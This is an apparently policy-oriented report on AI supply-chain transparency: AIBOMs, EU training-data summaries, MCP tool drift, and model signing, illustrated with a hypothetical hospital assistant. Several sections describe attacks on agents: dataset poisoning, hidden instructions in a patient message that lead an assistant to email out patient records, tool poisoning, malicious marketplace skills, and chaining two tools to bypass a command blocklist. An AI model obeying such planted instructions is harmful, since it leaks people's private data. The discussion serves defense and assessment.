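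A dataset's name is almost no help against poisoning. Suppose Clinic Dialogues has 400,000 conversations, and an attacker slipped in 250 of them before its release. As with the XZ Utils backdoor, the hash would still match the official release. A reviewer who read 1,000 conversations chosen at random would have about a 54% chance of seeing none of the 250 (0.999375^1000), and might not recognize one if they saw it. If somebody later identified the planted conversations and published their hashes, Larkspur could search its manifest for them within minutes. Fernhill couldn't, because it has only the dataset's name.

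Test contamination is sometimes easier to rule out. If Larkspur reports that its model answered 92% of a set of medical questions correctly, the model may have memorized some of the answers from its training data. Checking this normally means searching that data for the questions, including reworded copies. But if Larkspur stopped collecting data in March and the examiners wrote the questions in June, the dates alone are enough to rule out contamination.

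### The EU's public summary

Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. This information is therefore most likely to be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark these gaps openly, but Fernhill still couldn't tell from a marked gap whether a recalled dataset was involved.

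The EU has put some limits on this secrecy. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
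|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images or another type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
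| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used for training. The provider of an image generator trained on LAION-5B would probably have had to name it. But if Larkspur had used 40 public text datasets of equal size, each would be 2.5% of the total, and it wouldn't have to name any of them.

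The summary also gives only a rough idea of the dataset's size. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The provider doesn't have to give the exact mixture of data. The summary leaves out documents that a system searches while running, unless the model learns from them. It does include the month of the latest data collection, which helps readers judge whether a test's questions could have been in the training data.

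The summary could therefore help with the recall of a major dataset, but would rarely help anyone find a few poisoned records. California's AB 2013 also requires high-level summaries, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

### How providers have complied

Compliance started slowly. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI and Google for giving only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

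On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the summaries its researchers could find. By early December the total had risen to 80, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. That list is preliminary, since one summary can cover several models.

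AIAL's researchers grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. The grades are their own judgments, not legal rulings. Two summaries from Pleias, a small French developer, earned some of the highest grades. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

The omissions the researchers found in August are more informative than the grades. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. None listed the domains they had scraped, although the template calls for them. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

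Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider trained on a particular work, and it could easily overlook a dataset that a provider left out.

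### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have a commercial reason to keep training data secret, because the choice and mixture of data affect how good a model is and competitors could copy a successful recipe. The Commission accepted part of this argument when it left the exact mixture out of the template. But a list of sources reveals much less than a full recipe, and some customers don't need the list. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a company worried about European privacy law could ask for an attestation that the data met its requirements. The company would then depend on the supplier's honesty, although a false attestation could breach the contract.

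Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU's rules may create legal exposure for providers elsewhere. That is a burden for developers, but one stated purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* criticized the final template for not requiring enough detail. Rightsholders who sue must still prove that a developer used their work.

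Listing the sources of a huge dataset takes effort, but small developers have done it, and Tech Policy Press argued that well-funded laboratories should be able to as well. Some of those small developers set out to build open models, so they had less to protect. Their summaries show that the work is feasible, but a company like OpenAI might still lose something by doing it.

Publishing a dataset's records could expose private messages or lead people to illegal images. LAION's cleanup suggests a way to avoid this. Child protection organizations supplied hashes, and LAION searched for matches without either side publishing the images. A commercial developer could run the same kind of search on a secret dataset and report the result.

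LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Thiel thought that a scrape of the whole internet should not have become a public training set without much more careful checking. Both points are reasonable, since open release let many developers train on the flawed list but also let Thiel find the flaw. No outsider could have run his search on a secret dataset, so a lack of reported problems in a secret dataset is not evidence that it is clean.

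## What changes when the system is an agent with tools

Complete records for larkspur-chat-8b and its training data would still leave out much of what WardPlan 5's assistant can do. The assistant can also read files, move appointments and send messages, because Fernhill and the hospital give it the tools and permissions.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. It can run on the user's machine or on another company's, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) notes that connecting to a remote server takes only a web address. When an agent starts, its software requests a list of tools from each server, with a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each tool. The model reads the descriptions, chooses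 a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool's code.

A tool's description therefore affects how the agent behaves. If someone adds "always use this tool first" to a remote search tool's description, the model may well call that tool first, whereas rewriting image-decoder's documentation would change nothing in WardPlan.

### The parts of an agent

An inventory of the assistant would need to cover at least nine kinds of parts.

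| Part | Example in WardPlan 5's assistant | When it becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Local packages | Image-decoder and other ordinary libraries | When Fernhill builds the product |
| Instructions | "Never move an appointment without asking the patient" | When Fernhill builds the product |
| Model | Larkspur-chat-8b, on the hospital's own server | When Fernhill builds the product |
| MCP servers | A text-message service and its list of tools | At start-up |
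| Skills | A guide to rebooking patients after a canceled clinic | At start-up |
| Credentials | The key that opens the hospital's calendar | At start-up |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | While running |
| Data sources | Patients' messages and clinic timetables | While running |
| Other agents | An insurer's agent that answers questions about coverage | While running |

A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the agent loads the instructions and may run the scripts with its own privileges. An attacker can therefore hide something harmful in the scripts or the text.

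An SBOM made during the build can describe only the parts of an agent that exist by then. A hosted model can change at any time, and a user can add a skill in the middle of a session. The SBOM is still worth having, and Friedman and Leiserson argue that an AIBOM should include or accompany a full SBOM, covering the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools.

### One coding agent at 9:00 and 10:00

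Suppose Fernhill's developers use a coding agent to maintain WardPlan. The agent has three local packages and two remote tools, each run by a different company. Issue-search looks up customers' bug reports, and version-lookup finds the latest release of a library. Fernhill makes an inventory at 9:00 and checks it an hour later.

| Entry | At 9:00 | At 10:00 | Is the 9:00 entry still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
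| agent-core | Version 3.2.0, hash 61f0...d29a | Same | Yes |
| git-client | Version 1.8.4, hash b7c3...0e51 | Same | Yes |
| test-runner | Version 5.0.1, hash 2a9d...f804 | Same | Yes |
| issue-search | Web address, hash of the tool's description | Same address, new description | Only the address |
| version-lookup | Web address, hash of the tool's description | Same address and description, new code | Yes, but the tool behaves differently |

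At 9:20, the company behind issue-search rewrote the tool's description. At 9:40, the company behind version-lookup changed that tool's code, and the tool now also returns unfinished test releases. Fernhill installed nothing and received no new version number in either case. Comparing hashes would reveal the first change but not the second.

Even the local part of the list can go out of date, because a coding agent can install packages as it works. If the agent installed a fourth package at 9:50 to run a test, the three original entries would still be correct, but the list would be incomplete.

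A tool's behavior can change even when its server's version doesn't. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their servers' versions stayed the same, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The sample is small, and a changed response may be harmless, but the result does mean that a correct version number is weaker evidence about a tool than about image-decoder.

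### Remote tools that change

A change in a tool's code can reverse the effect of a request. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asks the server to create a code repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.3.0 creates a public one and version 1.4.0 creates a private one.

Suppose Fernhill's coding agent reads the description from version 1.4.0. It needs to create a private repository, so it correctly leaves the setting out and waits for a developer's approval. Meanwhile, the server's operator rolls back to version 1.3.0 because of an unrelated problem. The developer then approves the request, which specifies the tool but not the version that should handle it, and the server creates a public repository for Fernhill's code. Kim and Kang reproduced this with real releases of the server, though they recorded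 the requests locally and published nothing.

The GitHub server's description changed between the two versions, so a client that checked the description could have detected the change. In other cases, a tool's behavior changed under the same description. For example, an older release of DBHub, a database tool, changed data even in read-only mode, while a later release with the same description rejected the identical request.

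The largest study of such changes, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), examined all 21,643 servers listed in the official public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or web address, and 370 had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same registered name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

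The 51% figure overstates how unstable the registry is because it excludes servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed, and the most common change was a rewritten description, which might only correct a spelling mistake. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the same registry for 89 days and found that about three quarters of the servers never changed. In a typical 30-day period, 12% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed.

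Both studies also miss the changes that most affect an agent. The registry stores a short description of each server but not the tool definitions that the model reads. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared tools across the release histories of 515 servers. By the latest release, developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the tools in the first one. That figure covers each server's whole history, so it can't be compared directly with Bharti's monthly rates, but it suggests that tools change a good deal more than registry entries do.

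Remote servers also disappear. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, tried to contact 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers from the registry on October 24, 2026, and again a month later. The number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119. Liu and colleagues monitored servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, and saw the share that worked fall from 73% to 52% in 12 weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of the internet-facing servers confirmed in one July scan were missing about three days later, though many of those may have been short-lived experiments that no hospital would use.

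Some of these changes would be easy to catch. A client could save a hash of each tool's description when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the hash changes. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, clients did not alert users to changed definitions. The protocol's July revision helps a little by specifying how long a client can rely on its copy of each tool list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Neither measure would detect new code behind an unchanged description, as with version-lookup.

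### Permissions and combinations

Suppose the hospital gives WardPlan's assistant one tool that reads files and another that sends email. An attacker posing as a patient sends a message with hidden instructions to open the patient list and email it to an outside address. If the model follows these instructions, the hospital leaks its patients' data.

Neither tool has a bug. There is no CVE to match and no patch to install, so a perfect list of both tools' versions and hashes would raise no alert. The danger comes from what each tool may do and from having both in the same agent. Here are two ways the hospital could set them up:

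```
Setup A
  read-file     may open: all hospital files      approval: none
  send-email    may write to: any address         approval: none

Setup B
  read-file     may open: clinic timetables       approval: none
  send-email    may write to: current patient     approval: staff member
```

The same attack would succeed in setup A and fail in setup B. But both use identical software, so they would have the same SBOM.

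A tool's permissions often come from the key or user account it runs with. A calendar tool can open whatever its key allows, which may be one clinic's calendar or every clinic's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a warning in MCP's documentation that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". A tool meant for timetables may therefore be able to open anything the user can.

The more tools an agent has, the harder it is to check their combinations. Two tools can run in two orders, but 12 tools form 132 ordered pairs (12 × 11), and longer sequences add more. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically searched for dangerous sequences in 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools.

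In one of their examples, a tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files. A second tool on the same server writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to put the forbidden command in a file, then ask the first tool to run that file. The first tool allows this because it checks only the request, which looks harmless. Reachability analysis would not find the connection, because neither tool's code calls the other. They are connected only when a model or a user runs one after the other.

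The search produced 27,123 reports, of which 31% involved a sequence of two or more tools. Zha and colleagues tested 150 reports by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 that involved a sequence and 105 of the 130 that involved a single tool. For the 19 confirmed sequences, they also ran the last tool without the earlier steps, and the harmful effect never occurred. A reviewer who examined only that tool could therefore have approved it. The 31% is a share of reports and doesn't measure how many servers are at risk. The study looked only for sequences within one server, so it would miss a harmful combination of a file reader from one company and an email sender from another.

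Agents increasingly use tools that take actions rather than only read data. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis of tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Publishers can label their tools with safety information, such as whether a tool only reads data, but the labels are optional. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined a random sample of 400 servers and found that 58.8% of their tools had no such labels. A label is also only the publisher's claim, and MCP's specification treats it as untrusted.

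### Weak servers and malicious skills

MCP grew quickly, and many of its servers are poorly maintained. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects across six marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. The official registry alone held 49,562 records by October 2026.

Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1%. After checking a sample by hand, he estimated the true share at about 7.6%. Most of these servers let other machines connect without proper authentication, an ordinary mistake that has little to do with AI. The scan found no tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, but *Exposed by Design* reports it on 47 of 414 servers tested over the internet. The studies tested different servers in different ways, and Kraishan's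 scan would miss disguised instructions, so it is still unclear how common the attack is.

Skill marketplaces are harder to assess because their own scanners disagree widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports figures for three marketplaces in March 2026.

| Marketplace | Skills | Share flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 18,412 | 46.8% |
| Skills.sh | 86,800 | 23% |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | 6% |

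A company that banned every flagged skill would lose nearly half of ClawHub, but confirmed attacks are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behavior in 157, or 0.16%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports high-severity findings in 5.2% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, but those findings include vulnerabilities as well as deliberate attacks. The 5.2% figure may be an underestimate, because 17% of the skills in the original collection had disappeared before the analysis, and marketplaces are more likely to delete bad ones.

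The best-documented attack took place on ClawHub, the main marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. In early February 2026, security researchers linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers gave the skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, the attackers had needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

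If Fernhill had kept a list of its agents' skills, it could have searched the list for the malicious names as soon as researchers published them. But the list might not have included the program that did the stealing. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% included an instruction for the user or agent to install something else first, on the pretext that the skill needed it. The skill's hash would cover that instruction but not the download, which an attacker could replace at any time.

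### Proposals for an agent bill of materials

Researchers published several designs for an agent bill of materials in 2026. The simplest adds a few fields to an ordinary component entry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes listing everything that influences an agent while it runs, including its instructions and the initial contents of its memory. Following its example, the entry for an MCP server at the hospital might look like this:

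```
{
  "name": "clinic-files",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "hash": "SHA-256:8d07...41be",
  "permissions": ["read:/timetables"],
  "last_audit": "2026-11-02"
}
```

The survey presents this as a concept, with no software to produce it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes a more detailed entry that also records each tool's description and risky inputs, whether the tool brings data in or sends it out, and where it asks for approval. A program could use those fields to flag any agent that can both read patient files and send email.

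*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a format that focuses on what an agent has the authority to do. The format records the agent's tools, permissions, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs, and whether the agent can delegate work to other agents. It also records how much the agent can do on its own, which the G7's list leaves out. For packages and models, the format refers to an existing SBOM or AIBOM.

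Dutta and Moharir used their format to describe 13 open-source agents. They then made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified all 33. This test is easier than it sounds because the researchers made each change in the same files that the software compared. If someone gave a real agent a key with broader access without updating its file, the software would not detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations.

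Comparing files could still be useful. If Fernhill supplied one with each release, the hospital could see at once that WardPlan 5.1 could now send email without approval. The hospital might otherwise miss a change like that, since it may be only a single line in a settings file.

Other designs record what happened in a particular run. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a bill of materials that lists the skills used in one run, with their sources and versions. This information may be scattered across settings, logs and inventories, and linking it takes extra work.

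*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Agent-BOM, which links an inventory of the agent's models, instructions, tools, skills and memory to a record of its inputs, decisions and actions. If WardPlan's assistant emailed the patient list to a stranger on Tuesday, an investigator could trace the email to a note in the assistant's memory, and the note to a message that arrived on Monday.

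Li and colleagues built this for OpenClaw and staged four attacks, including one in which a harmful instruction stayed in memory from one session to the next. They could reconstruct all four, but that doesn't show how well the method would work on a real attack that nobody had planned for. The record would also contain patients' messages, so the hospital would have to protect it as carefully as its patient files.

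Neither test measured whether the people who receive these records make better decisions or respond faster, the same gap that remains for SBOMs.

An organization also has to know which agents it has. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a detector that searches staff computers for running agents and their settings files. It reads the settings in each user's profile, but many agents also accept settings from project folders. If a Fernhill developer added an MCP server in a project folder's settings, the detector would miss it.

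### Cloud software as a precedent

Suppliers of cloud software already face the problem of describing something that keeps changing, since they run it on their own servers and may update it several times a day. If the hospital used 40 cloud services that were each updated five times a day, and every version came with its own SBOM, it would receive 200 SBOMs a day.

In its 2026 guidance, CISA warns that delivering SBOMs at this pace may overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It suggests that an application programming interface (API), through which one program can request data from another, could keep up by capturing snapshots. The hospital's scanner could then request the current SBOM from each service when a new flaw was disclosed, so the hospital would not have to receive and file every one. The guidance does not settle how often producers should deliver SBOMs or whether cloud software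 needs extra fields.

Fernhill could similarly take a snapshot of the assistant at start-up and whenever a tool list, skill or permission changed, and keep the old ones. If the hospital discovered on Friday that the assistant had sent a suspicious email at 10:40 on Tuesday, it could request the snapshot in effect at that time. Most snapshots would repeat the one before, so storing only the differences would save space.

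The precedent has limits. A cloud provider usually has an exact specification of the software it deploys, and CISA thinks this may offset some of the difficulty. Fernhill has such a specification for its own code, but for the text-message service it has only a web address and a list of tools. To complete the snapshot, the service's operator would have to offer a similar interface. Until then, Fernhill should mark the code behind the tools as a declared unknown.

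Fernhill's snapshot would also have to record the list of tools that the assistant itself received. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of remote servers that the July revision of MCP allows a server to return different tools depending on what the client declares it can do, so a separate monitoring program could receive a different list.

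## Which forms of disclosure would help a downstream user assess risk

Starting with the questions a downstream user has to answer is more useful than compiling a complete record. For WardPlan 5's assistant, such a record could run to thousands of lines, most of which would never affect a decision at the hospital. Five questions cover most of the cases described so far.

| Question | When the hospital would ask it |
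|---|---|
| Do I use X? | Researchers find a flaw in larkspur-chat-8b |
| Do I use something made from X? | The flaw is in larkspur-base-8b, an ancestor of the hospital's model |
| Is what I run what the supplier listed? | The hospital has downloaded a model file from a public site |
| What has changed since I reviewed it? | A tool begins to behave differently |
| What can it reach? | An attacker sends the assistant hidden instructions |

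X could be a library, a model, a dataset, a tool or the company that supplied one.

### Seven designs compared

Suppliers could publish a full list of components, provide one on request, or give every customer a short list with the gaps marked. They could keep the list private but be required to answer specific questions about it. They could also sign statements about their products, let an independent party check them, or notify customers when a component proves faulty.

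The ratings in this table are judgments, not measurements. "Yes" means a design would usually answer the question if the supplier did what the design requires. "Partly" means it would do so only in some cases.

| Design | Use X? | Made from X? | Same as listed? | Changed? | Reach? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public list | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Anyone can search it at once, but suppliers will leave out what they consider secret |
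| Full list on request | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Suppliers may tell a customer more in private, but the customer's copy goes out of date |
| Short core with declared unknowns | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Most suppliers could fill it in, and users can see where the lineage stops, but it leaves out permissions |
| Duty to answer queries | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Suppliers can search their private records, but users must know what to ask and trust the reply |
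| Signed attestations | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Users can check a file exactly, but not the claims about it |
| Third-party checks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | A tester can see secret records and try to misuse the tools, but the results soon go out of date |
| Notices of faulty components | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Users don't have to search, but they hear only about faults that the supplier has noticed |

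No single design answers all five questions, but several answer questions that others leave open. The best combination is probably a short core list for every customer, signed files, a duty to answer queries, and notices about faults.

Suppose Larkspur names Clinic Dialogues in its AIBOM and marks the rest of its training data as withheld. The compilers of a health forum archive then recall the archive because it contains stolen medical records. Fernhill searches the AIBOM and finds no match, but it can see that some sources are withheld, so Larkspur could still have used the archive. Fernhill asks Larkspur, which searches its private records and confirms that it did. Fernhill can now notify every hospital that uses WardPlan 5, and Larkspur has revealed only one more of its sources.

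CISA already recommends part of this for ordinary SBOMs. Its 2026 guidance says that authors who remove security information should have a process for recipients to ask about it.

Fault notices would not cover ordinary updates, which can also cause trouble. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, the law firm Foley's advice to manufacturers, describes a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. Without an update history, the factory may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary decline in performance. Foley recommends contracts that require vendors to give notice of important changes before they reach production.

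Accurate component lists from before and after an update may still not show what happened in between. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a component list doesn't show how a change was made, such as which AI model made it and whether anyone checked the result. If Fernhill's coding agent rewrote part of WardPlan's own code, the list of outside components might stay the same.

Fernhill can list the permissions that each tool needs, but only the hospital knows which calendars its key gives access to. The hospital therefore has to combine Fernhill's list with its own settings to work out what the assistant can reach.

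### Friedman and Leiserson's proposal

In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson proposed introducing AIBOM requirements in stages. Suppliers would first have to know what is in their AI systems, while a working group agreed on what suppliers should later share. Their memo offers 18 basic fields as a starting point, in addition to a full SBOM.

| Purpose | For each model | For each dataset |
|---|---|---|
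| Identity | Name, version, other identifiers | Name, version or date, location |
| Integrity | Hash or equivalent | Hash or equivalent |
| Governance | License | License, sensitivity of the data |
| Provenance | Direct supplier, original developer, lineage, supporting documents | Direct supplier, creator, supporting documents |
| Needs more work | Role in the system | Original sources, lineage, country of origin, processing history |

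The list separates a model's direct supplier from its original developer. If Fernhill downloaded a copy of larkspur-chat-8b from a hobbyist's page, the hobbyist would be the supplier and Larkspur the original developer. Fernhill would then know that someone other than Larkspur had handled the file.

Suppliers would mark any facts about a dataset's origins that they don't know or won't disclose. Friedman and Leiserson suggest testing any field by whether suppliers can readily obtain the information, whether it helps them or their customers respond to security risks, and whether different organizations will record it the same way.

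Even before this list is available, contracts could start by requiring a supplier to know what its products contain, answer questions about risks, and keep track of what it doesn't know. Fernhill could keep this inventory private and use any format that worked. Friedman and Leiserson cite the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, which already requires an inventory of custom software and the outside components in it.

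Customers could then make two kinds of request. They could ask Fernhill to work out whether a new risk affected WardPlan and what to do about it. Or they could ask whether WardPlan contained a particular component or anything from a particular source. As a precedent for the second kind, the memo cites a US requirement that government contractors certify that they don't use hardware from three named Chinese companies.

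The memo includes draft legislation for the later stages. An official would have 540 days to publish the minimum elements of an AIBOM, with help from a working group from industry, universities and civil society. The law would require the official to consider 21 fields but wouldn't make any of them compulsory. Within another 180 days, the government would have to start requiring AIBOMs in its contracts for AI systems. If Congress passed such a law at the start of 2027, the requirement might not appear in contracts until late 2028.

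Friedman and Leiserson think that either a working group or a duty to keep a private inventory could work alone, but that each would carry risks. A working group with no prospect of a requirement could turn into an academic exercise. A duty to keep a private inventory would depend on suppliers' own assurances, and customers would have to question every supplier whenever a new threat appeared.

Their order makes sense given the record of SBOMs, because a supplier that doesn't know its components can't give anyone a useful list. But suppliers can easily neglect an inventory that no customer sees. The hospital might not find out that Fernhill's inventory was poor until an emergency. It could reduce that risk with an occasional drill, such as giving Fernhill one day to name every product that contains image-decoder.

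The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Annex IV calls for technical documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets and testing, though Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act doesn't specifically require an AIBOM. Suppliers prepare this documentation for regulators, so a hospital may never see it. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on those models, but exempts many open-source models. Fernhill might therefore have a right to information about a commercial model but not about larkspur-chat-8b.

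### The case for a longer list

Friedman and Leiserson object that the G7's 48 elements (by their count) can't serve as a minimum. The 2021 US minimum for SBOMs contained the elements considered necessary for SBOMs to work. The G7 calls its elements "not mandatory", so one supplier could fill in ten, another could fill in a different ten, and both could say they had followed the guidance. Some elements, such as "security controls", are also too open-ended for suppliers to complete in the same way. Friedman and Leiserson add that, unlike the US government with SBOMs, the G7 didn't base its list on input from a wide range of suppliers and users.

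The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its list as a first step. According to CyberScoop, CISA said the list reflects the consensus of G7 experts and will expand as AI advances. A broad list also gives toolmakers early notice of the information customers may want.

The longer list also covers how data moves between the parts of a system, which outside services the system uses, and what happens to users' data, all of which the 18 basic fields leave out. A hospital may care more about where its patients' messages go than about a dataset's license. The G7 group thought a field for autonomy could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) calls this a point to monitor as the use of agents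 grows.

A contract needs a short list that every supplier must complete, and Friedman and Leiserson are right that the G7's guidance doesn't provide one. The hospital could still use the G7's list to choose extra questions about a system that handles patient data.

A short list isn't necessarily useful. The SPDX profiles that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe require so few fields that a valid entry can omit a model's limitations and lineage. Friedman and Leiserson's list covers lineage better, but includes limitations only through links to other documents.

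### How model signing works

Neither list would show that the model on the hospital's server is the one Larkspur described, but a digital signature can. Google (2025) announced a stable version of a free program for signing models, which it developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the file format. For larkspur-chat-8b, the process would work like this:

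1. Larkspur's program computes a hash of each file in the model's folder, including the weights and settings.
2. The program puts the hashes in a single list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only Larkspur holds, and saves the manifest and signature in a separate file.
4. The hospital's program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
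5. The hospital's program checks the signature with Larkspur's public key, which anyone can have.

If an attacker changed a single weight, the hashes would no longer match. If the attacker also edited the manifest to hide the change, the signature check would fail.

An attacker who stole Larkspur's private key could sign anything in its name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by using short-lived keys. As *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains, the signer logs in through a service such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore checks the login and issues a one-time certificate that links the signature to that identity. A public log records the signing, so Larkspur could also watch for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

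A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. The XZ Utils attacker had become an official maintainer, so a valid signature from a maintainer would not have exposed the backdoor. A signature also doesn't show where the hospital's copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file signed through Sigstore has the same signature on every site that distributes it.

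The same limit applies to an attestation, a signed statement about how someone made a model or what it contains. Suppose Larkspur used real patients' messages but signs a statement that it didn't. The hospital can confirm that Larkspur made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but those checks won't reveal that the statement is false.

The signature makes it harder for Larkspur to deny making the claim. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a mismatch between a bill of materials and the product could itself be a breach of contract. Foley warns that a supplier's own attestation may not be strong enough evidence for a major lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, and recommends audit rights as well.

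### Signed originals and compressed copies

Many people run smaller, compressed copies of a model, such as clinic-mix-8b-q4, instead of the files that the developer signed. Someone other than the developer often makes these copies. The hobbyist who made clinic-mix-8b-q4 could sign it, but the signature would show only who published the file, not whether it contains a backdoor.

A better test is to repeat the compression and check that it produces exactly the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. For 148 of them, the original weights and any data used to guide the compression were available. But none recorded the full computing environment, including the compiler and processor settings, which can change the result, so by the paper's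 strict standard, nobody could verify any of the 198 from the published information alone.

The zero was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the computing environment. Some files can still be reproduced if missing details are supplied. Liu and Tsai tested this on four repositories with better documentation. From the published information alone, they couldn't reproduce any of the files compressed with a popular 4-bit method. After they supplied two missing details, they exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

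They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers used that setting and signed a record of their inputs, anyone could repeat the compression and compare hashes. The results would have to match exactly, because the researchers made a targeted change that their statistical test for tampering missed.

### How training-time attestation works

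Repeating Larkspur's training would cost far too much, so the hospital can't check it in the same way. An alternative is to have someone other than the developer observe the training and sign a record of it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a small platform that does this. If Fernhill used it to fine-tune a model, the process would be:

1. Fernhill uploads the starting model, the dataset and its training settings.
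2. The platform runs an approved training program in an isolated environment, where Fernhill can't run code of its own.
3. The platform records the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It computes hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out, and signs a record that links them.
5. It writes and signs an AIBOM that refers to this record.

The hospital could then check that its model file came from this training run. If it had the hash of a recalled dataset file, it could also check whether that file was among the inputs. This is stronger evidence than a statement from Fernhill, because the platform handled the files directly.

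Producing the AIBOM added about 0.4 seconds in tests where training a model took between 13 and 231 seconds. A much bigger drawback is that developers can run only a few approved kinds of training on the platform, none of which would produce a chat model like Larkspur's. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

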